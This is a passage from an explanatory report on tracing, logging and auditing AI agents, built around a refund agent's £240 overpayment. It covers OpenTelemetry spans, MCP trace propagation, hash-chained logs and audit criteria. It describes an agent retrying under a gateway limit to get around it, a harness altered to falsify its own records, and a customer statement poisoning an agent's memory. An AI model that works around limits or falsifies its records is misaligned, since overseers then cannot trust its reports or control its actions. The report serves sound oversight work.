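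When the harness starts a run, its tracing library creates a random identifier for the trace and opens the first span. Every later span carries the trace's identifier, its own identifier, and the identifier of its parent, the span that caused it. A trace viewer uses the parent identifiers to draw the run as a tree.

OpenTelemetry, the open standard that Traccia builds on, has conventions for naming the spans and fields of AI systems. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the usual shape: an `invoke_agent` span at the top, with a `chat` span below it for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. The £240 kettle refund might produce this tree (the names and times are invented):

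```
invoke_agent refund-agent              14:03:01 to 14:03:12
    chat model-large
    execute_tool get_order
    chat model-large
    execute_tool check_claim           the returns-checking firm
    chat model-large
    execute_tool create_refund         14:03:09 to 14:03:10
        tools/call create_refund       the request to the payment company
    chat model-large
```

The most useful fields for the retailer come from two documents, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*:

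| Span | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | `gen_ai.agent.name` | refund-agent |
| `invoke_agent` | `gen_ai.agent.version` | 3.2 |
| `invoke_agent` | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | conv-5519 |
| `chat` | `gen_ai.request.model` | model-large |
| `chat` | `gen_ai.response.model` | model-large-2026-09 |
| `chat` | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 2150 |
| `chat` | `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 46 |
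| `execute_tool` | `gen_ai.tool.name` | create_refund |
| `execute_tool` | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | call-7 |

There are two model fields because a developer may request a model by a general name and get whichever version the provider currently serves under it. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If the input token count jumps from 2,000 to 30,000 from one model call to the next, a tool probably returned a very long result.

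A third field, `gen_ai.provider.name`, is less reliable when several companies are involved. Many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models, and OpenTelemetry warns that the field may not match the actual provider. An investigator should compare the field with the model named in the response and the server's address.

### What a default trace leaves out

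Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, tracing libraries should not record instructions, messages or model outputs unless the user opts in, because they are large and often sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in. The default trace therefore shows that the agent looked up the order, had the claim checked and made a refund, but not that it refunded £240 for a £40 kettle.

A developer who wants to record the content can put it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes of data. The retailer could then let its engineers see every timing while only the complaints team can open the conversations. In April 2026 the conventions still had only a to-do note for the reference format, so the retailer would have to choose its own.

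The conventions aren't final. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI fields in all five releases from v1.37 to v1.41, and in May the conventions were still marked "Development". In June the project moved them to a separate repository so that they could change on their own schedule. Wang (*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, 2026) found that the new repository was also marked "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. A retailer that adopts the conventions should therefore record which version its software uses and keep that note with the old traces.

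### Libraries that use different names

A trace can also be complete and still hard to search. Version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions renamed `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, but libraries that already used the old conventions are supposed to keep using them until the user switches. Other libraries use their own names. Groves (2026) ranked several libraries in the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*. Some adapters replace the standard names with their own, one library sends token counts as text instead of numbers, and another attaches tool calls to the parent span instead of giving each call its own span.

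Groves works at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, and he presents the ranking as his personal opinion. But the problem he describes could affect the refund agent, because a mismatched field name produces zeros on a dashboard and no error message. If the retailer's compliance team searches for spans with the tool name `create_refund` and the library records that name in a different field, the search finds no refunds on a day when the agent made 2,000.

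He recommends checking the raw spans and suggests using OpenTelemetry's Weaver tool, which compares them with the conventions. The retailer can also compare the number of `create_refund` spans each day with the number of refunds in the payment company's list.

OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that adding tracing to each new framework takes substantial engineering time, and that the project is testing whether a team of agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the result.

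### Passing the identifier to the payment company

The harness sends the trace's identifier to the next service in a short text value named `traceparent`:

```
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
}
```

The first two digits give the version of the format. The long string identifies the trace, the shorter one identifies the calling span, and the final `01` means the caller is recording this trace. The format comes from W3C Trace Context, a web standard. In an MCP request, the value travels in `_meta`, a field reserved for information about the request.

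A tool server that supports tracing reads the value, opens its own span with the retailer's span as the parent, and passes an updated value to any service it calls. Some MCP software already did this before the protocol documented it. Model Context Protocol explains that it then standardised the names because if one library wrote `traceparent` and another added a prefix, the receiving software wouldn't recognise the value and the trace would break. The names became part of the specification on 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that all four of its main software kits supported the new version that day.

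According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a trace can now follow a tool call into the tool server and beyond, and appear as a single tree. This requires every company to send its spans to the same place, but the payment company is unlikely to send the retailer a detailed record of its internal systems. More realistically, each company would store a partial tree with the same identifier, so the retailer could at least ask the payment company to look it up.

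### Where the trace breaks

The payment company's tool server can drop the identifier even when nothing is broken. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* explains that the Ruby software kit passes `traceparent` through unchanged but doesn't depend on OpenTelemetry, so the server's developers have to connect the value to their own tracing. If they don't, the server receives the value but doesn't use it. A company may also deliberately start a new trace at its own border, because an outsider can send any identifier.

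The refund goes through as usual, and the retailer's trace ends in a normal-looking span. The companies now hold these pieces:

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's harness | Trace identifier, conversation, order of the steps | What happened inside the payment company |
| Retailer's gateway | Payment reference, £240, time | The conversation |
| Payment company | Refund number, payment reference, £240, time, key used | Trace identifier, the customer's complaint |
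| Returns-checking firm | The claim, the catalogue call, the answer "approve, £240" | Payment reference, the refund |
| Model company | Times and token counts, and perhaps the prompts for a while | Whether any tool ran |

Even the status of the last span may be wrong. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, notes that an MCP tool can report a failure inside a response that counts as successful at the protocol level. A tracing library that checks only the protocol-level status would then record a failed refund as a success. The retailer should therefore check the result itself or the payment company's list.

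Two other changes in the July release affect what the companies share. Older MCP servers could issue a session identifier that each later request had to repeat, so both sides had a common label for a group of calls. The protocol no longer includes that identifier. A server that needs to connect several calls now returns its own identifier, such as a basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Traces record arguments only if someone opts in, so a default trace doesn't contain the new identifier.

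The release also deprecates MCP's logging feature, which lets a server send log messages to its client, and recommends OpenTelemetry for structured records. The old feature will keep working for at least a year. But if the payment company switches to OpenTelemetry, its messages will probably go to its own monitoring system, and the retailer will see fewer of them.

### Rejoining the pieces

The best way to link the retailer's trace to the refund is for the harness to copy the refund number from the tool server's result into a custom field on the `create_refund` span. This needs no help from the payment company, and the retailer can then find the exact entry in that company's list even if the retailer records nothing else from the result. If the refund tool accepts a free-text reference, the harness can also put the trace identifier there, so that each company's record points to the other's.

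Without a refund number, the payment reference is the next best choice. It identifies the order, but not always the refund. If a customer returns two £20 mugs from the same order in one afternoon, two entries have the same reference and amount, and only the times can distinguish them.

Matching records by time alone is much less reliable. Suppose refunds arrive independently of one another, at an even rate of 2,000 a day. Another refund would then fall inside a given two-second window about 4.5% of the time. If the two companies' clocks may differ by up to five seconds either way, the window has to be ten seconds long, and the figure rises to about 21%. During a sale with ten times the usual traffic, even the two-second window would contain another refund about 37% of the time. An investigator should therefore use times only to check a match based on a reference number.

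The returns-checking firm's records are harder to link because the firm never receives the payment reference. The harness should send the firm an order or claim number and keep a copy. In the kettle case, the retailer could then ask for one entry instead of the whole file. The firm might be more willing to share that, though it could still refuse.

### What the platforms record

The retailer can fill some gaps with logs from its cloud and model providers, whose default logging settings vary widely. The table lists the settings shown in their documentation in late 2025. These settings change, so a deployer should check the current documentation before relying on them.

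| Service | Recorded by default | Must be switched on | Kept for | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail, a log of calls to AWS services | Who called a Bedrock model, and when | Many agent-level events, which AWS classes as data events | 90 days in the free event history; longer if the customer stores a copy | Prompts and replies |
| Amazon Bedrock model invocation logs | Nothing | Full prompts and replies | As long as the customer chooses | Models outside the account and region |
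| Amazon AgentCore | Basic metrics, such as the number of calls | Traces, which also need tracing code in the agent | As set in CloudWatch | Steps that the tracing code doesn't cover |
| Microsoft Purview Audit | Who used Copilot, when, and which files it read | Longer retention and some non-Microsoft AI apps, at extra cost | 180 days on the standard plan | The text of prompts and replies, which Microsoft stores separately |
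| OpenAI Agents SDK tracing | Model calls, tool calls, handoffs and guardrails, with their content | Nothing, but developers can turn content off | As set by OpenAI | Everything, for customers with zero retention |

A retailer that kept the default AWS settings would have little evidence of what its refund agent did. CloudTrail would show that the agent called a model four times on Tuesday at about 14:03, but it would not record the £240. The event history only goes back 90 days, so these entries would be gone if the customer complained in the fourth month.

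The invocation logs would help much more. Each prompt contains the conversation so far, so unless the harness has compacted it, the prompt for the last model call would include the order record, the sub-agent's answer and the refund. The logs therefore capture tool calls indirectly. The retailer has to turn on logging before the refund happens, because AWS can't recreate the logs afterwards.

Unlike OpenTelemetry, OpenAI's kit for building agents records content unless the developer turns this off, and it sends the traces to OpenAI. This makes debugging easier, but a developer who adopts the kit without reading the settings may be sending customers' messages to OpenAI's log viewer.

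Microsoft's Agent 365 relies more on the developer to set up reporting. It offers a software kit based on OpenTelemetry for reporting what an agent does. If an agent comes from another platform, its steps appear in detail only if it uses the kit or an equivalent connection. An agent may appear in Agent 365's list without either.

OpenAI and Anthropic also offer compliance interfaces that let a company export its staff's activity and conversations for review. OpenAI's is for ChatGPT Enterprise, and Anthropic's Compliance API, launched in August 2025, is for business customers of the Claude apps. The names could mislead the retailer's compliance team, because the refund agent reaches its model through a developer API, so an export of employees' chats wouldn't include the kettle conversation.

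### Sampling, redaction and zero retention

Full traces are expensive to keep. Snowflake, which sells storage for agent records, observes that teams often sample or drop them to save money and then find gaps when they need the data. The concern is reasonable despite Snowflake's commercial interest, because if the retailer keeps a random 10% of its traces, it has only a one in ten chance of having the trace for any particular disputed refund.

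The chance of having a complete record of a run falls when companies sample separately. If the retailer, the payment company and the returns-checking firm each keep a random 10% of runs, all three keep the same run only one time in a thousand. The last two digits of `traceparent` exist partly to prevent this by letting the other companies follow the caller's choice, but they don't have to follow it.

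Sampling decisions made at the start of a run also can't take into account how the run ends. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available when a span opens so that they can guide sampling. These include the operation, provider and model, but not the amount of a refund. Tail sampling would suit the retailer better, because the software holds the spans until the run has finished and then decides whether to keep them. It could keep every run that made a refund and 5% of the runs that only answered a question about delivery times.

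OpenTelemetry recommends that code that uploads content to separate storage run whether or not the span is kept. The retailer could therefore have a stored conversation with no span pointing to it. Filing the conversation under the order number as well would let the retailer find it without the span.

Eom, Groves and colleagues, in *Datadog Agent Observability natively supports OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, point out that a company can redact its records, removing or masking sensitive text, before they leave its own network. But a rule that masks every long number may remove the card number and also the payment reference, which is the best way to match the two companies' records.

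The retailer can replace the reference with a code computed from it and a secret key. The same reference always gives the same code, so entries still match. A hash computed without a key would be unsafe for short order numbers, because someone could hash all ten million seven-digit numbers in seconds and look up the original. The codes match across companies only if the companies use the same key, so the retailer and its suppliers would have to share one or keep the payment reference readable.

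Under a zero-retention contract, a provider agrees not to store the customer's prompts and replies. Without such a contract, OpenAI keeps API content for up to 30 days to detect abuse, according to its 2025 documentation. Zero retention protects customers' privacy and limits the damage from a breach of the provider's systems. But the provider can't supply a missing prompt later, so the retailer's own copy becomes the only one. Before signing such a contract, a retailer should make sure that its harness stores the records it will need and keeps them for at least as long as the law requires.

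### Who asked for the refund

A complete trace can still fail to show who was responsible. Suppose the retailer's five agents all use one payment key, a setup known as a shared service account. The payment company's log then records every refund under the same name. If one agent starts overpaying, the log can't show which one, and switching off the key stops all five.

Giving each agent its own identity solves this part of the problem. The payment log would identify the refund agent, and the retailer could block only that agent. The log still wouldn't show which customer or clerk the agent was acting for, or that a sub-agent had supplied the amount.

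*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes three measures to make agents easier to oversee: identifiers that show which agents take part in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person could give an agent limited authority that outsiders can verify. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind most "log in with" buttons. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third links the two and states what the agent may do.

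Part of this was already possible. A 2020 extension to OAuth, called token exchange, defines a token that names both the user and whoever is acting for them. When the returns-checking sub-agent calls the product catalogue, its token could contain:

```
{
  "sub": "customer-8841",
  "act": {
    "sub": "claim-checker",
    "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first `sub` identifies the customer everyone is acting for. The outer `act` identifies the current actor, the claim checker, and the inner one identifies the agent that called it. A login service signs the token, so neither agent can change the names without invalidating the signature. If the catalogue company logged the token's contents with each request, its log would show the whole chain for the £240 price.

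However, the token shows only who had authority, not what anyone asked for, so it would not reveal that the customer never asked for the price of six kettles. Under the 2020 standard, the inner names are for information only, and a service should base its access decisions on the user and the current actor. The returns-checking firm would also have to accept tokens from the retailer's login service or exchange them for its own, and either would require an agreement between the two companies.

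Companies have adopted the simpler parts of these proposals first, such as Agent 365's agent identities and the usernames in AgentCore's login tokens. OpenTelemetry has a field for an agent's identifier, to be filled in where it applies, but whoever writes the span can enter any value. MCP requests have carried the calling software's name and version since July, but these are also self-reported.

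Delegation across companies has made less progress. The same release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) brought its login rules closer to OAuth and OpenID Connect. The changes it describes cover things like checking which login service issued a response and renewing access. None requires a token that names both the user and the agent, so a tool server can follow the new rules and still record only the user or only the agent.

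Until suppliers accept such tokens, the retailer can do the linking itself by giving each agent its own payment key and recording the customer's account number, the agent's identity and the refund number together on the span. This gives the retailer the full chain for its own part of the run, though outsiders would have to trust the retailer's records.

### Recording the version of outside tools

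Suppliers can change a tool after the retailer has tested it, so a trace should also show which version each run used. The model uses a tool's description to decide how to call it. If the payment company changes the description of the amount from "in pounds" to "in pence", the model will send 4000 for the kettle instead of 40. The gateway's limit of 250 would then block the refund. Without the version, an engineer comparing traces from before and after the change would see the same tool name in both.

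A changed tool description may not reach every run at once. According to Model Context Protocol, an MCP server's list of tools has, since July, included how long clients may reuse it. If the limit is one hour, a harness that fetched the list at 13:55, before the change, could still be using the old description at 14:30, while another copy of the same harness has the new one. The date of a run is therefore not enough to establish which description the model received.

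Default traces don't show which version of a tool an agent used. As of April, OpenTelemetry's conventions recommended recording a tool's short description where available, but advised against recording full definitions by default because of their size. The tool span had no field for the tool's version. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* defines the `mcp.protocol.version` field as the version of the protocol, which can stay the same while every tool on the server changes.

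The retailer can save space by storing each version of the tool list only once. Whenever the harness fetches the list, it computes a fingerprint of it, saves the full text if the fingerprint is new, and records the fingerprint on the first span of every run. If the list takes up 20 kilobytes, saving it with each of a day's 2,000 runs would use 40 megabytes, while saving a 64-character fingerprint with each run would use about 0.13 megabytes. The retailer can also use the fingerprints to detect unexpected changes, since a new one on a day with no planned upgrade is a reason to check what changed.

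Skills need the same treatment. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. If the retailer takes a refund-handling skill from an outside publisher and lets it update automatically, the publisher can in effect rewrite part of the agent's instructions. The harness should fingerprint both the instructions and the scripts. Alternatively, the retailer can keep a fixed copy and update it only after testing.

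A fingerprint of a tool's description can't detect a change in the tool's behaviour if the description stays the same. The returns-checking firm could replace its sub-agent's model overnight, and the tool would still appear in the retailer's harness as `check_claim` with the same two inputs. The retailer could ask the firm to include a version number in each answer, then store that number on the span. It could also send a few test claims each day, similar to the daily check for content filters. If one test claim was for a single kettle, any answer other than £40 would be a warning.

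## Whether the records are enough for an audit

With joined traces, refund numbers and tool versions, the retailer can follow the £240 refund through its own systems. An auditor must also decide, from records she can trust, whether the refund broke a rule and who was responsible. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether an agent complied with a policy and assign responsibility if it didn't. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that judgement. Auditing is examining the evidence and reaching a verdict.

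### Five conditions and their measures

A complete verdict covers the action, its context, whether it complied, who was responsible and how far the evidence can be trusted. Nian and colleagues attach a condition to each of these, with two measures:

| Condition | Main measure | Additional measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record | Share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
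| Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases that the record shows | Steps or time in the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules that the record can decide | Delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of relevant actions with a full chain back to whoever started them | Average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Level on a four-step scale, from freely editable to signed | Time it takes to verify the record |

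Suppose five actions matter in the kettle run: the order lookup, the claim check, the sub-agent's catalogue call, the clerk's approval and the refund. The retailer's records include all of them except the catalogue call, so action coverage is 4/5, or 80%. If the auditor needs the name, time, arguments and result of each action, and the records hold only names and times, the share of surviving fields is 2/4, or 50%. A log that listed every call without its arguments would have 100% action coverage but would not show where the £240 came from.

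A phase is a stretch of the run, such as a blocked attempt, a retry or a wait for approval. Suppose the agent requested a £260 refund, the gateway blocked it for exceeding £250, and the agent then requested £240. The refund looks routine if the record includes only the successful call, but the blocked attempt shows that the agent may have been working around a limit. An auditor who finds no approval phase also can't tell whether nobody approved the refund or nobody recorded the approval. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might solve this, but Nian and colleagues treat it as an open problem.

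The attribution chain for the catalogue call has three parties: the claim checker, the refund agent that called the checker, and the customer. If the returns-checking firm's log lists only the claim checker, the recovered chain contains only one of the three, and the action counts as not fully attributed.

Each deployer sets its own thresholds, and an agent's run is auditable only if it meets all of them. The paper gives no guidance on what values to choose. A more basic difficulty is that an auditor can't calculate the share of relevant actions the record covers without knowing how many took place. The kettle example lists all five actions, so its figures are easy to calculate. In a real audit, the total number of actions has to come from another source, such as the payment company's list of refunds.

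### A rule that the records can't decide

Suppose the retailer's policy says that a refund above £200 needs prior approval. The cloud company's agent service runs the clerk's approval screen, so three companies hold the relevant fields:

| Field | Who holds it | Value for the kettle refund |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Payment company | £240 |
| Time of the refund | Retailer, in its gateway log | 14:03 |
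| Approver, and the refund approved | Cloud company | The clerk, this refund |
| Time of the approval | Cloud company | Not recorded |

The clerk may have approved the refund at 14:02, or a manager may have asked her to complete the paperwork at 16:00. Compliance is undecidable because approval had to be "prior" and nobody has the time it was given.

Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let F₁ to Fₙ be the fields that the records preserve for each relevant step. The rule is decidable only if

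F ⊆ F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ

The condition fails if even one required field is missing from every set on the right. If the missing field is the approval time, more entries about model calls and order lookups would not help unless one of them recorded it.

The proof does little more than apply the definition of "decidable", and Nian and colleagues say the result isn't deep. It is useful in practice because it lets the retailer compare its rules with its log formats, then find and add the missing field before the agent handles any customers.

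The proposition needs care because a field may be essential only in some cases. A £40 refund complies with this rule whatever is missing from the approval log, so the approval time is required only for refunds above £200. The proposition also covers only rules that a program can check from recorded fields, which excludes rules such as "Treat customers fairly".

### One refund and every refund

The retailer might want to tell customers that a person approves every refund above £200. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim like this until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict can then be that the records support the claim, contradict it, or are not enough to decide it.

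Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. A single £240 refund is enough to contradict it if the approval log is complete for the period and contains no approval for that refund. To support the claim, the auditor also has to rule out unrecorded refunds. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories, one in which the agent made only approved refunds and another in which it also made an unapproved refund and left it out of its log. The agent's log is the same in both, so an auditor who reads only that log can't declare the claim supported.

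The paper works through an invented case in which a firm says that a person approves every external email from its agent. Its policy requires an approval that names the recipient and the attachment. Three systems write the records: the agent, a server that issues approvals, and a mail gateway. The claim covers March, and the auditor looks at four emails:

- For one email, all three records agree, so it complied.
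- For another, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation but the approval server's complete log has no approval. This contradicts the claim for the whole month.
- For a third, the firm lost the approval server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The auditor can't treat the missing log as a missing approval, so this email is undecidable.
- The last email appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's. A person may have sent it from the same account, so this one is undecidable too.

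These records are teaching material, and Zhao has not tested the method on a real agent. The retailer can still use the distinction between a missing approval and a missing log. If it can't show that the approval log was complete on the day of the kettle refund, it can't conclude anything about the clerk from an empty search result.

### What hash chains and signatures reveal

In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each log entry depends on the one before it:

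h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the new log entry, h_{i−1} is the previous fingerprint, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function, which computes the fingerprint. Suppose the returns-checking firm's log has three entries: the claim, the catalogue call and the answer. If someone changes the catalogue price from £240 to £40, the second fingerprint no longer matches its entry. If they then recalculate the second fingerprint, the third fingerprint no longer matches, because it was computed from the old one.

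But the hash function isn't secret, so someone who can edit the whole file can also recalculate every later fingerprint. Digital signatures make this harder because the editor also needs the signing key. They would help the returns-checking firm detect an intruder who lacked the key, but they protect the retailer much less against the firm itself, which has the key and could rewrite its log and sign it again.

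Deleting the last entry is even easier, since no later fingerprint depends on it and the shorter chain is still valid. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions and measured how often three designs detected the change:

| Change to the log | Hash chain | Chain with sealed batches | Chain, batches and outside anchor |
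|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show different people different histories | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only when they affected the last event. A sealed batch fixes this by committing to a whole group of events, provided the checker has the original seal. An outside anchor is a copy of a fingerprint that the log's owner can't change. Without one, two conflicting histories can each have a valid chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) likewise warns that a privileged user could rewrite its entire audit-chain table without being noticed unless somebody had stored the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

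As a simple anchor, the returns-checking firm could send the retailer its log's latest fingerprint every hour, usually 64 characters that reveal nothing about other clients. If the firm later supplied a log that didn't produce those fingerprints, the retailer would know the log had changed. The firm could still alter new entries undetected before sending the next fingerprint, so a shorter interval gives better protection.

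Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their fingerprints on a blockchain, which suits two companies that have no neutral party they both trust. They accept that a timestamping service or a public append-only log may be cheaper and simpler for companies that can agree on one. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also allows alternatives to a blockchain, but warns that if the operator controls an append-only log, outsiders must still trust the operator.

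Sealed batches could also help with the firm's refusal to share a file containing other clients' claims. The design arranges a batch's fingerprints in a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs until only one, the root, remains. The firm can then prove that an entry belongs to a batch of 100 by supplying only that entry and seven other fingerprints. The retailer could verify the catalogue call without reading anyone else's claim, but it would still depend on the firm to choose the right entry.

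### Events that never reached the log

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, including false entries. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* by changing a coding harness to falsify its own records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Such gaps also occur without tampering. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, 19 of its 28 runs had incomplete records, either for this reason or for one other. Across all the harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

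A careful reader can't reliably detect small changes to a record. Dai and colleagues made small changes to 115 records and asked language models and people whether anyone had altered them. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

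A second record worked much better. The researchers kept a ledger outside the harness that logged its traffic with the model and its actions on the machine. Comparing the two records showed which ledger entries the harness had omitted and which of the harness's entries had no match in the ledger and were probably invented. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records, under rules the researchers had fixed before those records existed. The runs were coding tasks in a sandbox, with one change per altered record, so the detection rate could be lower for a business agent whose records are messier.

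Few developers get, by default, a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None of the 16 frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept one. They used a language model to assess each framework's source code. A model from another company gave the same result for 15 frameworks and partial credit for the other.

The retailer already has second records of its refunds in its gateway log and the payment company's list. The payment company's list is better evidence because the developers who run the harness might also control the gateway. Order lookups don't pass through the gateway, so only the harness records the £40 price unless the order database keeps its own access log.

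### How strong the evidence is

Nian and colleagues report 617 security findings from six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, as evidence that the problem is widespread. Their scanner rated 269 critical and put 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

The paper explicitly uses these security figures as a proxy for auditability, on the grounds that a tool with unchecked inputs can't produce trustworthy records of its actions. That is plausible in some cases, but a project with an unsafe tool could still keep excellent logs, and one with a safe tool might keep none.

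Another scan in the paper shows how much a raw count can overstate the problem. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, but automatic sorting classified 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its extensions. Of the remaining 65, the researchers list 31 as confirmed and 34 as needing manual review. The other six projects have different designs, so their share of false positives may differ, but 617 shouldn't be read as a count of confirmed flaws.

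The scanner, the method described below for recovering authorship, and Aegis, which provides the evidence that runtime checks are practical, are all the team's own work. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this and call for independent replication. They haven't fully audited any deployed system, and they examined no commercial products. The Zhao paper shares several authors with *Auditable Agents*, so it adds arguments but not independent confirmation. A separate team ran the *Hearsay* experiments, which support the narrower point that a protected log can still be false or incomplete.

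Nobody seems to have a test that would settle whether an agent's records are enough for an audit. Wang and colleagues catalogued benchmarks for tracing what agents do and found none that evaluates the complete chain of evidence behind an agent's behaviour. Their catalogue isn't exhaustive, so such a test may exist.

### Recovering authorship when logs are missing

Sometimes only the agent's final text survives, for example because someone pasted it into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, describe a way to mark text so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote each part:

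1. Each agent has its own secret key. While the agent generates text, the software makes some words slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, in a pattern that depends on the key.
2. An auditor with a register of all the keys scores short stretches of the text against each one.
3. The auditor's software looks for places where the best match changes, and assigns each segment to an agent.

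In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. It also recovered much of the order in which agents contributed to the text, although this order may not match how they communicated with each other.

Another test used transcripts of failed runs with every agent's identifier removed. The method correctly identified the agent responsible for the failure in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the alternatives. This is a clear improvement but still far too inaccurate for assigning blame. The task differs from assigning tokens to agents, because an auditor may know which agent wrote every sentence and still not know whose mistake caused the failure.

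The retailer would find the method hard to use. It changes the model's word probabilities during generation, so the model company would probably have to support it. The returns-checking firm would also have to mark its sub-agent's text and put its key in the register. Even then, "£240" is too short to contain much of the pattern, and the marked text would not identify the catalogue call behind it.

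Later analysis can't recover a field that left no trace. A signature can reveal changes made to a log after it was signed, but it can't show that the log was still accurate at that point. If the returns-checking firm signs its October log in November, the signature can't rule out changes made before then.

### When context is shortened, stored or handed over

A log of tool calls also misses changes to what the agent knows. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose that the harness write a record whenever information moves from one place to another. These are the records most relevant to the refund agent:

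| Event | What can go wrong | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The harness shortens the context | The summary omits something the user asked for | Constraints and identifiers kept and dropped, with a link to the full transcript and its fingerprint |
| The agent writes to memory | It stores false or malicious information | The source, how far to trust it, who wrote the entry and the result of any check |
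| The harness merges memories | A statement loses the limits attached to its source | The original entries, the authority behind the new one and any entries it replaces |
| One agent hands work to another | Errors spread, or the other agent gets too much access | The task, the inputs and their sources, the permissions passed on and the result returned |

Every record also contains the time, the component that acted, any approval in force and the fingerprint of the previous record.

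Suppose a customer says early in a long chat that her old card is closed and the refund must go to her new one. The harness later summarizes the conversation as "customer wants refund for kettle", and the agent refunds the old card. The refund looks normal in the tool log, so an auditor can explain the mistake only with a record of what the summary dropped. This may happen often, since in one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

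Ordinary code can check whether a summary kept an order number by searching for the same characters. A constraint is harder to check because the summary may reword it. A language model has to compare the two versions, and it may make a mistake or follow malicious instructions in the text. The harness should therefore store the model's prompt and answer with the result of the check.

An agent's memory can spread a mistake to other customers. If a customer writes that "kettle refunds never need approval" and the agent stores this as a fact, the agent may later act on it in someone else's chat. A label showing that the statement came from a customer would let the harness block the agent from treating it as company policy.

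For the £240 refund, the handover record would show whether the retailer's harness sent the returns-checking firm the order's value, which was £40. If it did, the firm's sub-agent had the information it needed to detect the error. If it didn't, the retailer shares responsibility and can establish this from its own records, without seeing the firm's log.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their software on 120 normal runs and 120 runs with deliberate faults:

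| Record | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs flagged | Correct step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| All transfers, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| All transfers, with model checks as well | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The comparison favours the researchers' own design because they built the software and chose the faults, most of which occur in transfers that the other logs don't record. The results show that extra fields help to find this kind of fault, but not how common such faults are in practice. There were no false alarms in 120 normal runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, at 95% confidence.

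### How much to keep

The protected records take little storage and add little delay. If 2,000 refund runs a day each produce ten events, the records fill about 10 megabytes a day, at the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured. Their recorder added a median delay of about 48 millionths of a second per event. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 costs $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. At those rates, the retailer would pay about $0.46 or $1,377 a day, depending on the network. It would pay much less if it exchanged fingerprints with its suppliers instead.

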